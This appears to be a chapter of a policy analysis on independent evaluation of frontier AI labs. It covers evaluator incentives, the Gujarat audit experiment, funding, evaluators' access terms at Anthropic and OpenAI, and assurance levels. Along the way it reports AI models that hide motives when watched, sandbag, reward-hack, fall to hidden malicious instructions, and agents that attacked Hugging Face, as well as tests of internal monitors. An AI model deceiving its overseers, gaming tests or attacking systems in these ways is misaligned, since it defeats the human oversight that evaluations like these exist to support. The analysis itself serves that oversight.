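Independent organisations have neither a rival lab's motive to win nor a government's national loyalties, but they still need money, and the labs are the most obvious source.

An invented example shows the financial pressure on an evaluator. It could make $10 million from future work for a lab, and it believes its chance of getting that work is 90% after a favourable report and 50% after an unfavourable one. An honest bad report therefore costs it $4 million on average. If being caught softening a report would cost it $20 million in lost business elsewhere, it gains money on average by softening the report whenever the chance of being caught is below 20%. That chance may be much lower when the transcripts are secret and the model is unreleased.

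The bias can appear even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten evaluators would give the same model danger scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, because they use different harnesses and spend different amounts of time trying. A lab that knew which evaluator tended to score lowest could hire it and get a result about 3 points below the average. The arithmetic is the same as for reporting the best of ten versions, but here the lab selects the tester. Over time, lenient evaluators would get more work and strict ones might go out of business.

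Assigning evaluators at random would deal with both problems, because an evaluator's next contract would no longer depend on its last report, and the lab couldn't choose the most lenient evaluator. A large experiment in India tried almost the same approach with another kind of auditor.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm. Traditionally, each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to test whether different rules would produce more honest reports (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

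They took 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules. The other half carried on as before. The new rules made four changes:

- Plants no longer chose their auditors, who received their assignments at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Separate technical staff went back to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
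- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the plant was emitting. They reported only 7% of plants over the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements put 59% over it.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report that a plant met the standard when it didn't. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by a modest amount, about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the plants that had been polluting the most.

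Because plants were assigned to the new rules at random, the comparison is strong evidence that the package worked. It is weaker evidence about each part, since the plants got random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks together. The experiment also took place under a regulator that could punish polluters. A plant manager who expected no consequences from an accurate report would have had little reason to buy a filter.

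### What carries over to AI

The incentive is the same in both industries, so the Gujarat results are a good reason to distrust any arrangement in which labs pick and pay their own evaluators. The remedies used in Gujarat are harder to apply to AI labs.

| Change in Gujarat | Version for AI labs | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | An outside body picks the evaluator for each model | Few organisations can test a frontier model, and some have ties to a lab |
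| Central payment | Labs pay fixed contributions into a fund | Competing labs have to agree on who runs it |
| Back-checks | A second team repeats some of the tests | The team needs the same checkpoint and access, and may try harder or less hard than the first |
| Pay for accuracy | Evaluators earn more when later evidence confirms their reports | A missed danger may take years to appear, or never appear |

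The largest difference between pollution audits and AI evaluations is measurement. Two competent people measuring soot from the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings. If two teams disagree about whether a model can help someone make a weapon, one may be dishonest, or one may have written better prompts. A back-check for AI would therefore have to include the transcripts, so the second team could see what the first one tried.

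The number of labs and evaluators also matters. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many audit firms, so an auditor could lose one plant's goodwill without much consequence. There are only about five frontier labs and a handful of qualified evaluators, so the same people will keep dealing with each other. An evaluator who annoyed a lab in March might be assigned to it again in June and find its staff slow to answer emails.

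A plant or a model can also behave differently during an inspection. A plant manager can switch to cleaner fuel for the day, but only if they know the inspector is coming. A model may recognise a test without any help from the lab and change its behaviour, which would mislead even an auditor with perfect incentives.

Central payment is probably the easiest part to adopt, because it requires no agreement about how to measure danger. Random back-checks would be the next easiest. Government institutes would be natural candidates to run them, since repeating a tenth of the tests takes far fewer staff than running every test.

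### METR, Accenture and the money in 2026

METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* (The Straits Times). It also turned down payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that METR's recent assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid too.

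Refusing the labs' money removes the most direct pressure on METR, but it still needs their permission to see unreleased models. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A charity whose donors worry about AI could also feel some pressure to find risks, and a lab that disliked its report would point this out.

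Anthropic has chosen a different arrangement for its first embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. On 18 September 2026 it announced that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would do the work through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

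Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of the firm's staff to use Claude. Accenture earns money by helping clients adopt Claude, so a report that made Claude look dangerous could hurt Accenture's sales.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on the day of the Accenture announcement asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Tom's Guide attributes the letter to a group of evaluators. As a minimum, it asked that an evaluator

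- is not owned or governed by a frontier AI company;
- has no other significant commercial business with one;
- accepts no payment or reward that depends on what it finds.

Accenture appears to meet the first condition, since no frontier lab owns it, but it fails the second. It may meet the third on paper, since neither company has announced any payment that depends on the findings, but the hope of renewing a contract can have the same effect as a bonus. A stricter version of the third condition would also prevent the lab from deciding whether to rehire the evaluator.

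There are reasonable arguments for choosing Accenture. It can hire far more people than a nonprofit, and Anthropic wanted to start quickly. Its size may also protect it. A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, and a firm with annual revenue of around $70 billion could survive losing that. But the partnership's wider sales are harder to value, and the managers who run them may have more influence inside Accenture than the evaluators do.

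Accenture's ties to the industry could also work against favouritism. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. A firm that sells both companies' products has less reason to favour either one. But like both companies, it benefits when customers feel confident about buying AI, and that shared interest is the one most likely to make it soften a finding that would slow everyone down.

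Anthropic has acknowledged part of the problem. It said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and it was in talks with METR about METR taking part at its own expense. It also expects labs to work with several evaluators at once. Its arrangement with Accenture isn't exclusive, and Accenture plans similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

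Several evaluators are better than one if all of them publish, because readers can see where they disagree. But if the lab decides how much work each one gets, they could end up competing to be lenient, as described above. Accenture's plans make this a practical concern, because other labs will see how it treats Anthropic before deciding whether to hire it. A reputation for tough reports would attract some customers, particularly if rivals or regulators gave those reports more weight. Without that added weight, a lab in a hurry has little reason to prefer a tough evaluator.

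A pool could be fairly simple. If five labs each paid $40 million a year, they would raise the $200 million that Anthropic expects to spend on its own. The payments would need to be compulsory, or at least fixed for several years, so that a lab couldn't withdraw after a bad report. Whoever controlled the fund would have a good deal of power over all the evaluators. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations.

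Evaluators can also pay for tests themselves. Gray Swan, a start-up, says that it funds its public ratings of AI models and keeps editorial control. It tested models for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to avoid doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

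Nvidia's models performed badly, even though Gray Swan has also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia and might be expected to protect that business. One model was the most vulnerable of all to malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading, with a 94.3% chance of being compromised across 15 attacks. This is mildly reassuring about Gray Swan's independence. But the method suits models that anyone can buy or download, and the hardest decisions concern models that a lab hasn't released.

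### What the rules ask of evaluators

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives labs a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Labs that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, as well as evaluating the models themselves. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a lab that doesn't want outside evaluation a reason to set demanding terms and then report that it found no suitable evaluator.

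The Code leaves the lab to find its own evaluator, the same arrangement that did the most obvious damage in the old Gujarat system. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report auditor misconduct. Such a register could help remove a dishonest auditor after a complaint. It would do less about an auditor who is honest but lenient, because the company that hired the auditor would have no reason to complain.

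The AI Office's power to appoint independent experts is closer to the Gujarat reform, because the lab doesn't choose them. The office can use this power when it lacks information or suspects a serious risk. In routine testing, the lab still chooses who runs the tests.

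## Giving outside evaluators what insiders know

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger welcomed the first outside tests of dangerous abilities, including the replication test that Barnes's team had run on GPT-4. He was much less happy about using similar tests to decide whether a model was trustworthy. He worried that labs would settle on a standard in which an outside auditor tests a model's behaviour without seeing its internals or earlier checkpoints. A deceptive model might pass such a test, and if passing came to mean that a model was safe, it could become almost impossible to get labs to do more.

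His argument depends on the difference between hiding an ability and hiding a motive. If a model pretends to be bad at hacking, testers can train it further on hacking tasks. This training rewards success, so it will push the model towards its full ability unless the model can interfere with it. But if a model has goals its developers wouldn't want and behaves well whenever someone might be watching, it already gets full marks, so further training has nothing to correct. Testers can also check whether a break-in worked, but they have no correct answers to check a model's motives against.

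Hubinger concluded that checking a model for deception might be harder than preventing it. A tester has to catch a capable model that is trying to avoid detection, while a developer with a good enough training method never creates such a model. This concern was mostly theoretical in 2023. In later experiments by Apollo Research, models misbehaved more often once researchers deleted the models' remarks about being tested. These results make the concern more concrete, but they don't show that any current model is hiding long-term goals.

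### Testing whether a lab understands its model

Hubinger proposed that auditors examine the developer as well as the model. A lab would have to show that it understood what sort of model it had trained and why training had produced it, and the requirement would tighten as models became more capable. He thought the public would find this reasonable, since other industries don't normally release powerful products they can't explain. He also wanted to keep behavioural tests, partly because they might reveal the first clear case of a deceptive model, which researchers could then study.

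He conceded that nobody knew what proof of such understanding would look like. One candidate was causal scrubbing, in which researchers say which parts of a model produce a certain behaviour, then scramble the parts they have called irrelevant and see if the behaviour survives. But a lab could pass without explaining anything by claiming that the whole model matters for every behaviour, which would leave nothing to scramble. Another idea was to ask developers to fix a behaviour by removing data from the training set. Success would suggest that they knew where the behaviour came from. Doing this literally would mean retraining the model, and few institutions can afford to train a frontier model twice.

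So the proposal is more useful as a guide to what outsiders need to see than as a threshold in an agreement, a role it isn't ready for. An auditor can't judge a lab's explanation of its model from the model's answers alone, and would need earlier checkpoints, training data, and time with the people who made the choices.

### Four degrees of access

An outside evaluator can query a model remotely, read the lab's documents, interview its staff or work inside the lab. The table shows how far each kind of access, on its own, lets an outsider perform the five checks that a lab's own staff can.

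| Access | Right model | Full elicitation | Clean test set | Complete reporting | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying remotely | Only by comparing answers after release | Partly, with the evaluator's own prompts and tools | Yes for new questions, but not for the lab's own tests | No | Only actions visible from outside |
| Reading documents | If the lab supplies version records | Shows what the lab tried, but not what else might work | Shows the results of the lab's own search | Only against the records supplied | Yes, if they include the advice and the decision |
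| Interviewing staff | Gives leads | Shows what testers skipped | Gives leads | Can reveal runs missing from the records | Can reveal a decision that nobody carried out |
| Working inside | Yes, with access to training and release systems | Yes, with enough time and computing power | Yes, with access to the training data | Yes, with access to the run logs | Yes, with access to decision records |

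Most outside testing so far has been remote. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of areas including long-running autonomous work, deception, hacking and planning laboratory experiments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that labs sometimes let evaluators query a version that rarely refuses, or one of their best internal models. This helps a good deal with elicitation. But the evaluator still learns only about the model the lab connects them to, unless the lab also supplies some kind of cryptographic proof.

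Documents can fill some of the gaps, but their value depends on who chooses them. Suppose a lab's AI agents misbehave in 1% of 10,000 recorded runs. An evaluator who picks 300 runs at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one example. If the lab picks the 300, the evaluator learns very little from finding nothing, even if the lab chose in good faith.

The same applies to interviews. Say 40 people worked on a model's evaluations and four of them know about an abandoned run. An evaluator who talks to ten people at random has about a 70% chance of meeting at least one of the four. If the lab chooses the ten, it can reduce that chance to zero. An interview doesn't prove much by itself, since people misremember and some have grudges. It is mainly useful for learning which log to ask for.

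Charnock and colleagues argue for embedded assessments, in which evaluators have much the same access as an employee to a lab's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. An embedded evaluator can follow up a surprise the same afternoon, and the most sensitive material never has to leave the building. But evaluators will come across trade secrets they weren't looking for, and the lab's staff have to spend time helping them. A lab could also run a project on systems the evaluators never see, so even the last row of the table holds only if they know which systems exist.

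### Levels of assurance

A reader of an evaluation needs to know which of these degrees of access lies behind it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose labelling each audit with one of four AI Assurance Levels:

- AAL-1 is the best of existing practice as of January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about one particular system.
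- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information and makes them less dependent on the company's statements. They also look at risks across the company as a whole.
- AAL-3 has auditors take still less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and procedures.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the two highest levels infeasible for now, for technical and organisational reasons.

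This is a problem for anyone designing a pause, because a lab that slows down in response to a rival's result would want to rule out deception, and only AAL-4 would let it. An agreement made today could rely on AAL-2 at best, so it would need other ways to discourage lying, such as penalties and protection for whistleblowers. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that would carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They have an interest in more auditing, so their admission that its strongest form doesn't work yet is probably not self-serving.

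The levels also expire. Models, tools and user behaviour change constantly, and Brundage and colleagues write that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Under an agreement between labs, a clean result in March would therefore be weak evidence about June unless somebody had kept checking.

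### What the first visits found

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier lab's internal systems in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities Anthropic hadn't known about. Anthropic's engineers knew those systems far better than any visitor could, so the result is good evidence that insiders overlook things. The assessment doesn't show how many vulnerabilities remained, because one person looked at only part of the monitoring.

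After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research visited OpenAI to find out what the agents had done. According to Mother Jones, they initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. If all three were there throughout, that makes 18 person-days of work, about as much as the Anthropic pilot.

They couldn't query the model involved in the attack and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, as Charnock and colleagues note. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

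This problem will probably get worse. Labs' own agents can produce records faster than any team of people can read them, and an evaluator who needs AI to read them has to trust that AI. If it comes from the lab under investigation, the evaluator has a second model from that lab to worry about. More days on site would help, but having people read a large random sample might be more useful than having unreliable software read everything.

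In November METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. Outsiders could hardly have studied that by querying a finished model. The report has raised concern about how close the leading labs are to having AI build more powerful models on its own, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR's report is a useful example for coordination because it covers the pace of a lab's progress, which rivals considering a slowdown most want to know.

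### The terms each lab offered

In September 2026 Altman matched Amodei's promise to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. The terms followed in the autumn.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, has the lowest. Evaluators in that tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public.

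OpenAI named its four evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different job:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things to examine: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
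- METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors missed. A further assessment, of the monitors themselves, was only a preliminary agreement in November.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses after training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

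Apollo's question about training comes fairly close to what Hubinger wanted, because it is about both how a model behaves and why. Goodfire's work could help with this too. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and an outsider wouldn't normally treat a contractor's debugging as an independent assessment.

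The table compares the terms, drawing also on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A dash marks points that news reports left open.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 6 | – | –, but OpenAI must approve each one | – |
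| Duration | Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement | 4 months | – | 6 weeks from early December | – |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Code, data, training results and checkpoints relevant to the agreed questions | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | Model internals during training |
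| Staff interviews | METR has interviewed staff and wants interviews to be private | Staff chosen by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | – | Researchers approved by OpenAI, according to Mother Jones | – |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined; METR can dispute them in public | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect | Confidential information | Non-public information; Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions | Confidential information |
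| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | One report, covering released models only | Findings as the work progresses |

If Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, compared with three for METR's pilot at Anthropic. So OpenAI's programme is considerably larger than anything that existed in the spring. The main restrictions are on where the evaluators may look and whom they may ask.

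Under Transluce's terms, its staff will test at least one model that only OpenAI's employees use, but they may not publish anything about it. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The ban on publishing is the restriction that matters most to rival labs, because they need outside evidence most for unreleased models.

### Disputes over redactions

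Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in the talks, according to a person familiar with them.

At least under the terms METR and Apollo describe, neither company may now remove a finding simply because it is embarrassing. The difficult cases involve a fact that is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a lab might find a training method that makes its models much better at long tasks, and evaluators might find that the method also makes the models hide mistakes. The lab could reasonably want to keep the method secret. If the report omits the method, readers learn that the lab's models sometimes hide mistakes, but they can't judge how serious the problem is or whether other labs using similar methods should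 expect it too.

Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture could cause a similar problem. A model's design can affect how much of its reasoning people can read, so METR might need to know something about the design to judge whether monitoring will keep working.

Charnock and colleagues sensibly suggest that the lab see the report before publication and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, and the published version would say whether the redactions are material to its conclusions. Anthropic's terms go slightly further by letting METR contest a redaction in public, though METR can't reveal the redacted text. Readers then know there is a dispute but can't tell who is right. To settle it, someone employed by neither side would have to read the redacted passage. A government body could do this, and Charnock and colleagues want evaluators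 to eventually be able to take serious unresolved concerns to one.

Findings can be delayed as well as redacted. In September, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is reasonable, because a report on an unrepaired security flaw helps attackers find it. But it also means that a rival deciding whether to keep holding back doesn't learn of the problem until the report is published. An agreement could avoid this delay by having evaluators tell the other labs immediately that they have found a serious problem, then share the details once it is fixed.

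### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

In September, Altman promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's evaluators have very narrow access, and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee who had no Slack access and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues would struggle to do the job.

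Some of the best support for this criticism comes from OpenAI's partners and OpenAI itself. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. METR had proposed in October that evaluators assessing the alignment of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than what METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

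Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate, and gives each evaluator different terms. Apollo has agreed that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. All three reasons are legitimate, but an evaluator who hasn't seen the information will have trouble telling whether the lab is using them honestly.

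OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help establish best practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that its researchers use. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI also links the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, which, as far as anyone has reported, doesn't mention employee-like access. Transluce expects a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027, but it and OpenAI haven't settled the details.

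The critics are right that access to selected tests and approved colleagues isn't the employee-like access that was promised. Mowshowitz takes a similar view but is glad that OpenAI voluntarily started the programme, with credible partners and worthwhile questions. It should be easier to tell in 2027 whether the November terms are a first step or a retreat. Transluce has said it will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so outsiders will be able to see whether refusals become rarer.

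### The dismissals and what staff can say

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, who later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he wrote that Altman's promise had been "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

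The NPR story doesn't give OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, which companies often can't discuss publicly, and Korbak's role in helping outsiders examine an embarrassing incident isn't evidence of what they were. Dismissing him and then announcing narrower access than the chief executive had promised looks bad, but OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside organisations. One was METR, which had helped write the report on the attack, and a company determined to punish scrutiny would probably not have invited it back. The former employees' criticism of the terms doesn't depend on why they left, because anyone can compare the terms with the promise.

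The dismissals may discourage the remaining staff from speaking to outside evaluators. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI knows that a team left a bad result out of a report. If the engineer isn't on the approved list and approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, so the engineer can't raise the matter quietly. The engineer has also just seen a colleague who worked with evaluators leave the company. Even if the dismissals had nothing to do with the evaluators, a cautious person might say nothing.

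Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If the engineer did speak up, OpenAI could confirm the story, and Apollo could publish it. Apollo could also publish the missing result if it found it in records covered by its agreed access. If OpenAI declined to confirm the story and Apollo found nothing, the public would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and that this limited Apollo's conclusions.

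OpenAI has a fair argument for the rule, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a published error could do real harm. Apollo's right to say that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement also gives the company some reason not to refuse too often. But the rule, which works best for facts that leave a record, works badly for the mostly unwritten context that outsiders most need from insiders, such as a team's doubts about whether a test measures anything or a sense that everyone was too rushed.

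METR has asked labs to allow private interviews with staff. An evaluator could then keep a source's name from the employer and use what it learned to decide which records to request. The lab would get most of the protection it wants, because the evaluator would still publish only what it could confirm. This would work much better if the evaluator could choose whom to interview, because when only one person has spoken to the evaluator, even a careful request for a particular log may reveal who it was.

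### Why unequal access spoils comparisons

For a lab's own decisions, any of these arrangements is better than none. If METR finds a gap in Anthropic's monitoring, Anthropic can fix it regardless of what anyone was allowed to see at OpenAI. But an agreement between labs requires comparing them.

Suppose Labs A and B each have a 30% chance of hiding a serious problem. Lab A gives its evaluators broad access, and they would find such a problem 80% of the time. Lab B gives narrow access, and its evaluators would find one 30% of the time. Both teams report finding nothing serious.

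| | Lab A, broad access | Lab B, narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious problem before the assessment | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that evaluators would find it | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of a bad report | 24% | 9% |
| Chance of a serious problem after a clean report | 8% | 23% |

The two reports could use the same words, even though Lab B is almost three times as likely as Lab A to have a problem. A government that saw only the conclusions would treat the labs alike.

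The row for bad reports is more troubling, because Lab A is nearly three times as likely as Lab B to receive one, although it is no more dangerous. If an agreement requires a lab to pause after a bad report, regardless of how much access evaluators had, the lab that gave more access is more likely to have to pause, and its rivals will notice. Each lab then has a reason to offer as little access as it can without looking evasive, and to make that access sound as extensive as possible.

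Sharing an evaluator isn't enough to solve this. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, with much the same expertise and presumably the same standards. At Anthropic it has access close to that of the company's risk teams, while at OpenAI its first assessment is confined to one training run. If METR found more problems at Anthropic, a reader couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the labs and how much from the terms of access.

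Labs could partly solve this problem by agreeing on a minimum level of access before evaluations begin, and treating any report based on less as incomplete, even if it found no problems. The assurance levels would be a convenient way to set that minimum, for example by requiring AAL-2 from every lab covered by a pause. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a published standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If every evaluator did the same, readers could at least see which reports were comparable. Charnock and colleagues also propose that labs grant any request for information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they should tell the evaluator.

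Even when labs agree to the same terms, evaluators can get better access at one than at another. One lab may answer a request in an hour and another in two weeks, or one may keep good records while the other makes most decisions in conversation. An evaluator could report how long it waited and how many requests failed, but using those figures to compare two labs fairly would take a good deal of judgement.
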